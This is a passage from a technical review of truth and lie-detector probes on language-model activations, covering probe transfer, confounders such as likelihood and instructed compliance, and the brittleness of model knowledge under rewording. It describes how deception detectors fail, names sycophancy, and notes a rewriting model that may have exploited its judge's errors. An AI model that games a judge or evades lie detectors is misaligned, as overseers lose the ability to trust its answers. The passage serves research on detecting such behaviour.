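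This shows that highly specific directions exist, which ordinary training on one domain wouldn't reveal, but not that each direction belongs to a separate mechanism in the model. Several correlated entries can carry one signal, and deleting one direction may leave copies of that signal in others. Ying and colleagues note that this procedure is not an ideal way to erase a concept.

They also used a method called LEACE to remove all the linear information about truth in one domain, then retrained the probes. The probe for the erased domain fell to chance, while those for other domains still worked perfectly on their own data. But when tested on each other's domains, these other probes worked on some and failed on others. If all transfer depended on a single direction, we would expect it to survive or fail as a whole. The mixed result fits better with overlapping signals, each shared by some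 of the domains.

### Which directions affect the answers?

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Steering along specific directions thus made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while steering along the general direction made it about 7% less likely.

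Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. But the effects are small, and are mostly changes in the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The test also favours directions learned from facts. The general direction came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer comparison would include a test of sycophantic answers, where a direction learned from plain facts might do no better than the general one.

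### Training on many tasks

Probes trained on one task often transfer badly, so an obvious remedy is to train on many. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps on tasks not used in training. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks.

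| Method, Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA | 54% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Logistic regression trained on 41 datasets | 69% |
| Difference-in-means trained on 41 datasets | 70% |
| Logistic regression, with the test datasets also in training | 79% |

For Mistral 7B, the difference-in-means probe reached 77% accuracy. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

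Probes trained on a wider variety of tasks do better on new ones, which is evidence that the tasks share a signal. In the invented example, each extra training task increases the weight on the general entry relative to the weight on any one task's own entry. Training on 14 tasks would raise the AUROC on a new task from 0.67 to about 0.87. Without a general entry, it would stay at 0.50 however many tasks we added. The shared signal need not be truth, though. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so a probe might partly be detecting that model's style.

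Azizian and colleagues had less success with a smaller mix. When they trained on six of their seven question sets and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially in every case, and a nonlinear probe did no better. One linear probe trained on all seven sets nearly matched seven separate probes. Both results fit the table of invented tasks, where joint training works very well on the tasks in the mix and much less well on a new one.

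If a probe trained jointly on several domains succeeds, a single weighted sum of the activation's entries separates the two classes in all of them. Such a probe is useful as a detector when its uses are known in advance. But it may not work in a new domain, because it may have combined many domain-specific signals rather than found one general truth signal. The failures on sycophancy show that five types of truth can be too narrow a sample even when probes transfer very well between them. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

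A user who can't rule out unfamiliar tasks could set a stricter threshold. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that limits how many wrong answers the probe accepts. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on each left-out task. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A version of the method designed for multiple tasks cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

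## What do truth probes follow when they do not follow truth?

A probe trained on statements labelled true and false will use any property that correlates with the labels. If a confounder matches truth on every training example, we can't tell from the data which of the two the probe has learned. Training on more examples of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does testing on held-out ones.

A truth probe may follow likelihood instead of truth. When someone asks whether 11 is a prime number, a language model normally gives the correct answer, "Yes", a higher probability than "No". But if the question comes after many rounds of a game that rewards wrong answers, the model will give "No" the higher probability, although 11 is still prime.

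| Setting | Answer | True? | Likely? | Score of a probe that follows truth | Score of a probe that follows likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, plain question | Yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Training, plain question | No | no | no | −1 | −1 |
| Test, after the game | Yes | yes | no | 1 | −1 |
| Test, after the game | No | no | yes | −1 | 1 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 in training. At test, the probe that follows truth still has an AUROC of 1, but the one that follows likelihood drops to 0. Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game produced inverted scores for the same reason.

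Real probes probably learn a mixture of truth and other features. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and another averages 2 for likely answers and −2 for unlikely ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-in-means probe trained on plain questions gives the second entry twice the weight of the first. Its AUROC is about 1.00 on plain questions and 0.03 after the game, when the true answers are the unlikely ones. So a probe can score near zero even when the activation contains a truth signal, because the probe gives more weight to something else.

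The example also suggests a remedy, which is to take half the training examples from the game. Likelihood then averages out within each class, so the probe uses only the truth entry. Its AUROC becomes 0.92 in both settings, which is slightly lower than before on plain questions and much higher after the game.

### Characters who believe false things

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing probes follow by having three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs. A short system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) sets up each character, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five characters come from the present day, such as a conspiracy theorist, five from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five from history, such as a medieval physician.

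The three models answered yes-or-no questions on which the character's view conflicts with the facts, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. A language model and then the first author checked the answers and kept only the questions that the assistant got right and the character got wrong. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, so on this dataset the label agrees with factual truth.

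In this first version, the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. A second version therefore places both answers after the character's prompt. The true answer is now unlikely, out of character and contrary to the instructions, so any of these could mislead a probe. Three further tests try to separate them:

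| Test | Prompt | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A 17-round game in which wrong answers earn points | "Yes" to whether 11 is prime, which the model finds unlikely | "No", which it finds likely |
| Persona belief | Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply may disagree | 42, which contradicts Nora | 13, which agrees with Nora |
| Compliance | Give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13), which breaks the rule | [11], which follows it |

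In the text of the paper, the researchers write of eight earlier probes, but they report results for nine. The difference comes from the plain truth probe, which they describe together with their own adaptation of it to chat. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B with six of the nine, and with a new probe that the researchers propose:

| Probe's training data | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
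|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
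| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one of the three tests. Eight of the nine score below 0.4 on compliance. The remaining probe, which contrasts "Yes" and "No" as replies to "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

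The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC depends heavily on the prompt. It falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the character's prompt, but rises to 0.991 when both follow the assistant's prompt. In both versions, the model would not have given one of the two answers itself, so unnatural answers alone can't explain the drop.

### What the plain truth probe seems to detect

The plain truth probe scores 0.982 on likelihood, which is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's evidence that truth probes detect more than plausibility. However, the test doesn't show how a probe would do if the model had to recall the fact, because each round of the game includes the correct answer in a line such as "Factual assessment: Yes" just before the model replies. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches that line.

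The 0.070 on compliance is more puzzling. The plain statements in the training data came with no instructions, so compliance never varied and can't have been a confounder in the simple sense of the prime-number table. One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that the model represents false statements and forbidden brackets partly along the same direction, perhaps one for text that doesn't fit its context. A probe trained on false statements would then also react to the bracket, and the confounder would be a property of the model's representation as well as of the training data.

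The test also covers only a narrow kind of compliance. The plain truth probe reads the answer's last token, the closing bracket, which is also where the true answer breaks the rule. The probe might score higher if the true answer broke a rule about length or tone instead.

### Adding examples where the instructed answer is false

The new probe is also a logistic regression on simple facts. A third of its training examples are plain statements in chat format, a third are negated ones, and the rest are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt might be "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the question might be whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The false answer follows the instruction, and in all three models it gets more than 99% of the two answers'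 combined probability.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that perfect scores on the three tests are not very surprising, since the training was designed to separate truth from these confounders. The compliance result is still better evidence than that suggests. The training instructions specify the answer itself, while the test instructions concern only brackets, so the probe had to generalise from one kind of instruction to another. The score of 0.976 with the characters also reflects generalisation, since none of them appear in the training data.

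Confounders were only part of the plain probe's problem. Much of what looks like a probe following the wrong property can come from reading the activation at the wrong token. In an ablation that added the changes one at a time, reading at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the answer, raised the AUROC with the characters' prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. This was about four fifths of the total improvement, but compliance rose only to 0.164. Chat formatting then lowered both scores slightly. Adding the forced wrong answers raised them to 0.975 and 1.000, even without the questions about chemical elements.

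The new probe also works on two Gemma models, with AUROCs under the characters' prompts of 0.900 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 for Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 3, however, the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt does better, at 0.934. Fictional characters are the hardest. For the Harry Potter wizard, the new probe gets 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that facts about well-described fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

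On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers follow the character's prompt, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or this form of compliance must be affecting its scores. Von Klinski and colleagues expect there to be many more such confounders. They studied only single exchanges and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and note that in practice models tend to drift into such characters over long conversations.

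### Recalling something about the subject

A model can give a false answer because it has learned nothing about a subject, or because it has learned a misleading association. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model might answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Chicago often appears with Obama's name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If so, an error like "Chicago" should produce activations much like those for a correct answer.

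They tested this on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To find out whether an answer depended on the subject, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½·Σ P·log(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

where P and Q are the probabilities of the possible next tokens before and after the blocking. If the probability of "Chicago" fell from 0.8 to 0.1 and one other token made up the rest, the divergence would be about 0.28. It is 0 when nothing changes and can't exceed 0.69. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

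Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
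| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page views in the last row contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on these errors may largely be detecting whether the subject is well known. Most of the errors were unassociated, so a test on all errors would make the probe look better at judging truth than it is. Associated errors were about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular.

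The 0.69 for associated errors is well above chance, so the activations carry some information about correctness beyond recall. A better probe might find more, since this one used only the last layer and Orgad and colleagues got better results at the token where the answer appears. The threshold also affects the comparison because it is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below it, so the associated errors depend on the subject more strongly than those answers do.

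Standard truth datasets hardly test whether a probe follows association instead of truth. "The city of Paris is in Japan" pairs Paris with a country chosen regardless of whether the two are associated, so a probe could mark it false because the model finds no link. A harder dataset would include false statements whose terms are closely associated, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". But recall can't explain every result. Marks and Tegmark's probes for number comparisons transferred well to statements about Spanish translations, and a model doesn't compare 61 with 74 by recalling facts about 61.

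### Clues in the benchmark

A probe can also follow patterns that come from how researchers built the dataset. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets, running all of them on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. The paper describes the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as free responses from the model that were labeled afterwards.

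As a control, they scored answers from the text alone, using

score = cos(v(false answer), v(reference answer))

where v turns a text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting more. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, without access to any activation. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between four upper layers, got 0.96 there. When they repeated the test with answers that the model wrote itself, DRIFT fell to 0.62.

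Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of that drop to clues in the text, but the new test was also more difficult because planted falsehoods tend to be easier to recognise than a model's own mistakes. The text control isn't a realistic detector, because it compares an answer with the correct reference answer. A high score on this control shows that the dataset contains a possible shortcut, not that every probe uses it. Azaria and Mitchell's method, in the linear form used here, scored only 0.54 on the same dataset.

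On HaluBench, the same method and DRIFT both scored about 0.91. This is the study's best evidence of a real signal in the activations, but the paper gives two different scores for the text control, 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a diagram. If 0.77 is right, the wording still predicts the labels fairly well. On RAGTruth, where answers should follow supplied passages, the two probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, no better than chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39.

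Given these discrepancies, the study is more useful for showing why text-only controls are needed than for estimating how much other results are inflated. Azaria and Mitchell's check with the older model BERT suggests that their plain statements contain few such clues. Exam questions with written wrong answers, such as those in MMLU, need a separate check.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

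Binary probes label every statement true or false, even when the model can have no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested them on statements with invented names like those in Dies and colleagues' study, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They checked the names against databases and, for most kinds of name, through web searches. Their three datasets, about cities, medicines and word meanings, combine these statements with true and false ones, for a total of 22,655.

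Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let a binary probe abstain by setting its cut-offs with conformal prediction, as Azizian and colleagues had done. They counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels passed. In Llama 3 8B, a difference-in-means probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but it confidently labelled most statements about invented cities true or false. It also gave confident labels to words partway through a sentence. In one example, it correctly labelled a statement false at the full stop, then switched to true at a question mark in the text that followed.

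They infer that such probes find proxies for truth. The unfinished sentences are good evidence for this, since each sentence has no truth value until it names a country. The invented cities are weaker evidence, because a probe that has learned only to separate true from false need not give unfamiliar statements intermediate scores, even if it follows truth perfectly on familiar ones.

Their alternative, sAwMIL, has three classes and reads every token. Training has three stages:

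1. A linear classifier looks for the tokens that best distinguish one class, such as true statements, from the other two.
2. Only high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", keep the positive label.
3. A second linear classifier learns from these relabelled tokens.

The researchers do this once each for true, false and neither, then convert the three scores z into probabilities with

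p(class) = exp(z of that class) / (sum of exp(z) over the three classes)

after adjusting each score's scale. Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this probe classified statements better than the binary ones and transferred better between datasets. It also beat a three-class probe that was trained on the last token alone in 46 of 48 comparisons.

The comparison with binary probes isn't entirely fair, because only the three-class probes were trained on invented statements. Those probes may have learned to recognise made-up names instead of the model's lack of knowledge, which would be another confounder. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

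They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth along a single axis. But training with a third class can produce this result even when true and false statements lie in exactly opposite directions. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class's average gives (1.5, −1.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −1.5) for "false", which are at right angles.

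Steering better indicates whether the model uses a direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL, 0.41 for TTPD, and 0.16 for difference-in-means. TTPD is the binary method that Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements. So a binary probe can find a direction that affects the model's answers, provided that truth and polarity are uncorrelated in its training data.

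### Could a confounder explain the loss under typos?

None of these four studies tested misspelled or reordered statements, so we can only infer how they bear on Haller and colleagues' results. A confounder could cause the loss of separability only if it helped the probe on the original statements and became less informative after the change, so that refitting the probe couldn't restore separability. This rules out persona belief and compliance as causes for the activation probes, because Haller and colleagues' statements include no characters or instructions.

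Likelihood is the strongest candidate. If true statements had a log-probability 4 units higher than false ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group, a probe that tracked only likelihood would have an AUROC of 0.92. Typos that added random surprise with a standard deviation of 3 would raise the total to √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 and lower the AUROC to 0.78. Refitting the probe wouldn't help, because the noise is in the likelihood itself. This drop could occur without any change in the model's knowledge of the facts.

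Reordering could weaken the same signal in a different way. In "The city of Paris is in France", the country name, which is usually more expected in a true statement than in a false one, comes just before the full stop, where the probe reads. The reordered version, "In France, the city of Paris is", ends with words that are about equally expected in true and false statements. Likelihood explains the drop in separability from translation less easily, because translation hardly changed perplexity, although it may have narrowed the gap in likelihood between true and false statements.

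Failed recall could also reduce separability. If a model doesn't recognise "Pariw", the activations for true and false statements about it may both resemble those for an unknown city. If so, typos in the name should reduce separability far more than typos in "The city of", which would be easy to check. Failing to recognise the name would also be less of a confounder than failing to retrieve the fact. A three-class probe could be used to count how many misspelled statements move from "true" or "false" to "neither", provided it was first shown to distinguish unknown names from misspelled ones.

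Clues in word choice are a less likely cause, at least for reordering, which leaves them in place. Typos could hide them, especially in the exam questions.

The idea behind von Klinski and colleagues' repair suggests a way to test whether probes follow likelihood. Marks and Tegmark found that true statements about cities tend to be likelier than false ones, but that negated statements show the opposite pattern. A probe trained on equal numbers of negated and non-negated statements would therefore have much less reason to follow likelihood. Researchers could train one such probe on the original statements and another on misspelled ones, then compare the drop in AUROC with the drop for probes trained only on non-negated statements. If the drop were much smaller for the mixed probes, likelihood would account for a good part of the loss that Haller and colleagues measured, but if it were just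 as large, something else would have to explain the loss.

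## What does the loss say about what a model knows?

Better probes and cleaner controls might explain only part of the loss. The rest might arise because true and false statements really are harder to tell apart inside a model when their wording is strange. Haller and colleagues doubt that the model would still know the facts in that case. They consider two possible reasons why benchmark scores often change when researchers rephrase or reformat the questions. A model may have learned facts robustly but fail to apply them in the task (brittle performance), or its knowledge may depend on particular wordings (brittle knowledge). They conclude that brittle knowledge probably plays a key role, without ruling out other causes.

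On the rival account, the knowledge is intact. The strange wording may fail to retrieve it, or the model may retrieve it in a form that the probe can't read. These possibilities predict different things about the model's answers:

| Why separability falls | Answer to the strange wording | Answer to the plain wording | Effect of training for consistent answers on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact depends on its familiar wording | Often wrong | Right | Little |
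| The strange wording fails to retrieve the fact | Often wrong | Right | Should help |
| The probe can't read what the model retrieves | Right | Right | Not needed |

Wrong answers to misspelled questions are evidence against the explanation that the knowledge is in an unreadable form, but they don't help us choose between brittle knowledge and failed retrieval. The same is true of the fall in P(True), an output measure, although in the 70B Llama model P(True) fell much less than the probes' scores. The decline on exam questions that the 8B model answers correctly in the standard format also fits both explanations.

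*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a definition of access that needs no probe: knowledge is behaviourally accessible if some equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting gets a correct answer from the model without hints. This works poorly for true-or-false questions, since a model that guessed at random on five wordings would be right at least once 97% of the time. Open questions are a better test because lucky guesses are rarer. But a fact that the model could produce for only one wording of the question would still count as accessible, so the definition can't distinguish brittle knowledge from failed retrieval.

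### Paraphrases that undo a right answer

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to rewrite open-ended factual questions. A rewrite received no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the meaning had changed. Otherwise it was rewarded for differing from the other rewrites and, later in training, for causing another model to answer wrongly. The researchers then took the questions that each of eight models had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after rewriting.

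These are the results for four of the models on the SimpleQuestions dataset. The last column shows what we would expect after five rewrites if every question were equally likely to fail each time.

| Model | Wrong after one rewrite | Wrong after at least one of five | Expected after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 51% | 92% |
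| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% | 41% |

The failures are therefore concentrated in some of the questions, most of all for DeepSeek-V3. It answered about half of its questions correctly in all five rewrites and got the other half wrong in roughly three rewrites out of four. Its right answers to the original versions of that second half were the exception, and it may be too generous to say that it knew those facts. Llama's failures are more spread out. It got about half of the rewrites wrong for the questions that it missed at least once.

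Ordinary users would see fewer failures, because the rewriting model was trained to cause them. After one rewrite, Llama got 55% of another dataset's questions wrong with the trained rewriting model and 34% with an untrained one. The trained model may also have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, since the same judge checked whether rewrites preserved the meaning in both training and testing. GPT-5's low failure rate is reassuring, because it would presumably have been higher if many of the rewrites had changed the question's meaning.

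A fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on the choice between brittle knowledge and failed retrieval. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on rewritten questions from SimpleQuestions and tested it on another dataset, PopQA, with eight rewrites per question:

| PopQA questions answered correctly | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In every equivalent rewrite | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| In at least one | 24.3% | 23.0% |
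| Average over single rewrites | 14.3% | 17.0% |

After training, the model didn't answer more questions correctly in at least one wording, so it probably hadn't learned new facts. But among the questions it could answer in some wording, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 16% to 35%. Average accuracy over single rewrites also rose, which shouldn't have happened if training had only made the answers more uniform, right or wrong. Because the training used a different dataset, failed retrieval explains the improvement better than knowledge that depends on each fact's wording. Even after training, the model still got about two thirds of the answerable questions wrong in at least one wording.

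### Right answers under pressure

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context before each one, leaving the question itself unchanged. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers agreed on Palis.

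Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. They collected about eight such "neighbours" for each of 2,000 questions and defined a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB):

NCB = p(target) × (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m neighbours correctly. If the model always answers the main question correctly but gets three neighbours right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is about 0.69.

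In the main experiments, a single piece of interference lowered accuracy less than in the pilot. These are the accuracies for Qwen3 30B when other speakers supplied the interference. The questions come from the top and bottom 35% by NCB, and the model had answered all of them correctly in every initial attempt.

| Questions | Direct answer | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| High NCB | 82.4% | 90.4% |
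| Low NCB | 70.8% | 83.5% |

Asking the model to reconsider adds no facts, so the extra correct answers must have been available to it already. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable and sometimes made the drop larger.

Interference tests something different from strange wording because the context promotes a wrong answer. A model that switches to that answer may be following the other speakers even though it still encodes the fact.

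A training experiment supports this reading. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts it had got wrong, using rephrased questions and answers. It then scored 92.4% on plain questions but only 30.9% under interference. They then trained it to give the same answers with extra text in front of the question. Its score on plain questions barely changed, at 93.0%, but its score under interference rose to 60.6%. Some of the improvement may come from more practice on the same facts.

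### When answers and activations disagree

A model can also keep giving right answers while its activations change. Typos can sharply change the direction of activations, yet the 70B model's P(True) suggests that many of its verdicts stay the same. Shi and colleagues therefore measured stability separately from correctness, using 76,766 queries and 16 models. One measure tests whether the activation for a fact remains identifiable when the query changes, and the other tests whether the facts keep their arrangement relative to one another.

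The answer can also fail while the activations still carry the information, as Ahmad and colleagues found with Arabic claims.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on activations from 16 models to separate true statements from those that are not true. The second group included claims from well-known fiction and claims about invented things. The researchers then changed which statements counted as true, without changing their wording, retrained the probe and measured how far its boundary moved. The boundary moved most when they relabelled claims about invented things, and less when they relabelled fictional claims, which formed more coherent clusters.

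In a later version with 21 models, Dies and colleagues counted how many true statements the original probe accepted but the retrained one rejected:

retraction rate = accepted before and rejected after / accepted before

They also tried to make the same change in the models' answers. They put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of a true statement and asked whether it was true, false or neither. The table gives median retraction rates across the models:

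| Subject | Answers after invented statements | Answers after fictional statements | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 51–53% | 17–27% | below 2% |
| Word definitions | 49–67% | 29–34% | below 8% |

The two tests change different things, so they don't establish that a model's knowledge is stable while its answers are not. Retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, while adding 100 statements to the prompt can change them. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe, without retraining, to activations from the longer prompts.

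The retraction rate for answers also counts a switch from "true" to "neither". A long list of invented places could make the model more likely to answer "neither" in general, even if it still gave true statements a higher probability of being true than it gave false ones. The AUROC would then stay high despite many retractions.

The link with familiarity is also less direct than it looks, because Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the *added* statements, whereas Haller and colleagues made the tested statement less familiar. The true statements that models retracted are more relevant. Rare concepts such as "ptomaine" were a recurring theme among them in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, in 10. This suggests that models retract weakly learned facts first. But Claude Sonnet 4 proposed these themes from clusters of statements, and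 Dies and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

### Reading a signal and using it

A probe can find information in an activation even if that information doesn't affect the model's answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested for this in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question would be wrong. They then tried to correct the wrong answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations at one layer, just before the model began to answer. They tried six strengths, including negative ones that reversed the direction.

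The probes detected errors moderately well in the larger models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.752 for the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The probe's advantage is that it can flag a question before the model writes anything. Steering did not correct any wrong answers in any model at any strength.

Roy and colleagues allow that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that the intervention may have been badly calibrated. Because the intervention corrected no answers, it is worth checking whether it was too weak or destructive. Even irrelevant changes usually turn a few wrong answers into right ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, Qwen3 8B answered 21% of rewritten SimpleQuestions correctly on average, but got 38% of the questions right in at least one of eight rewrites. Knowing how many steered answers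 changed at all would help to explain why none were corrected.

Correcting answers is also a very demanding test of whether a model uses a direction, because one vector that separates right answers from wrong ones can't contain the name of every missing city or actor. The vector might affect how confidently the model answers without supplying the fact. The smallest models got about 90% of the questions wrong and probably hadn't learned most of the answers. Steering would be more informative on questions that the model gets wrong in one wording and right in another, since the model can produce the answers to those.

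Li and colleagues changed models' outputs by steering along truth directions, as did Marks and Tegmark, although Ying and colleagues found only small effects. So some truth directions affect outputs, but a probe's good detection score doesn't show that its direction is one of them.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined why probes and outputs disagree. They compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

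| Dataset | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements between the probe and the model's output, one or the other was uncertain, so the probe's lead may not mean that the model has knowledge that its output doesn't reflect. Only CREAK had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

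Part of a probe's lead over the model's answers can also come from its training, because the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ.

Their weighted average suggests a test for altered statements, which is to check whether a probe and P(True) misjudge the same ones. Suppose each misjudges 20% of the misspelled statements. If they misjudge the same statements, the information was probably missing before either measurement. If they misjudge different ones, at least one of them is right about each statement, and much of the apparent loss comes from how we read the model. Scores for individual statements could distinguish these cases, but average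 AUROCs like those of Haller and colleagues can't.

### Does a probe measure a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

A truth probe is accurate if its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Truth probes are very accurate on plain statements. But accuracy alone can't rule out confounders, since settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to check online.

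Coherence requires a probe's readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when only the wording changes. Altered statements test this criterion, and the results for negation and added context show that truth probes often fail to meet it. AUROC measures coherence only indirectly, because it doesn't compare a statement with its paraphrase. A direct measure would be the share of statements that one fixed probe classifies differently after rewording.

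Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's activations to work across subjects. Probes trained on varied data come closest. If each kind of wording needed its own probe, the information would be present, but we wouldn't have found a single representation of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated method if it worked generally, such as a reliable rule for reading difficult sentences at later layers.

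Use means that the state helps determine the model's output in the way a belief should. The main evidence comes from steering, and it is positive for some truth directions and weak or negative for others.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their behaviour. Training on diverse data gave consistent truth directions across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts. If we accept the four criteria, sensitivity to wording weakens that conclusion but doesn't refute it, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

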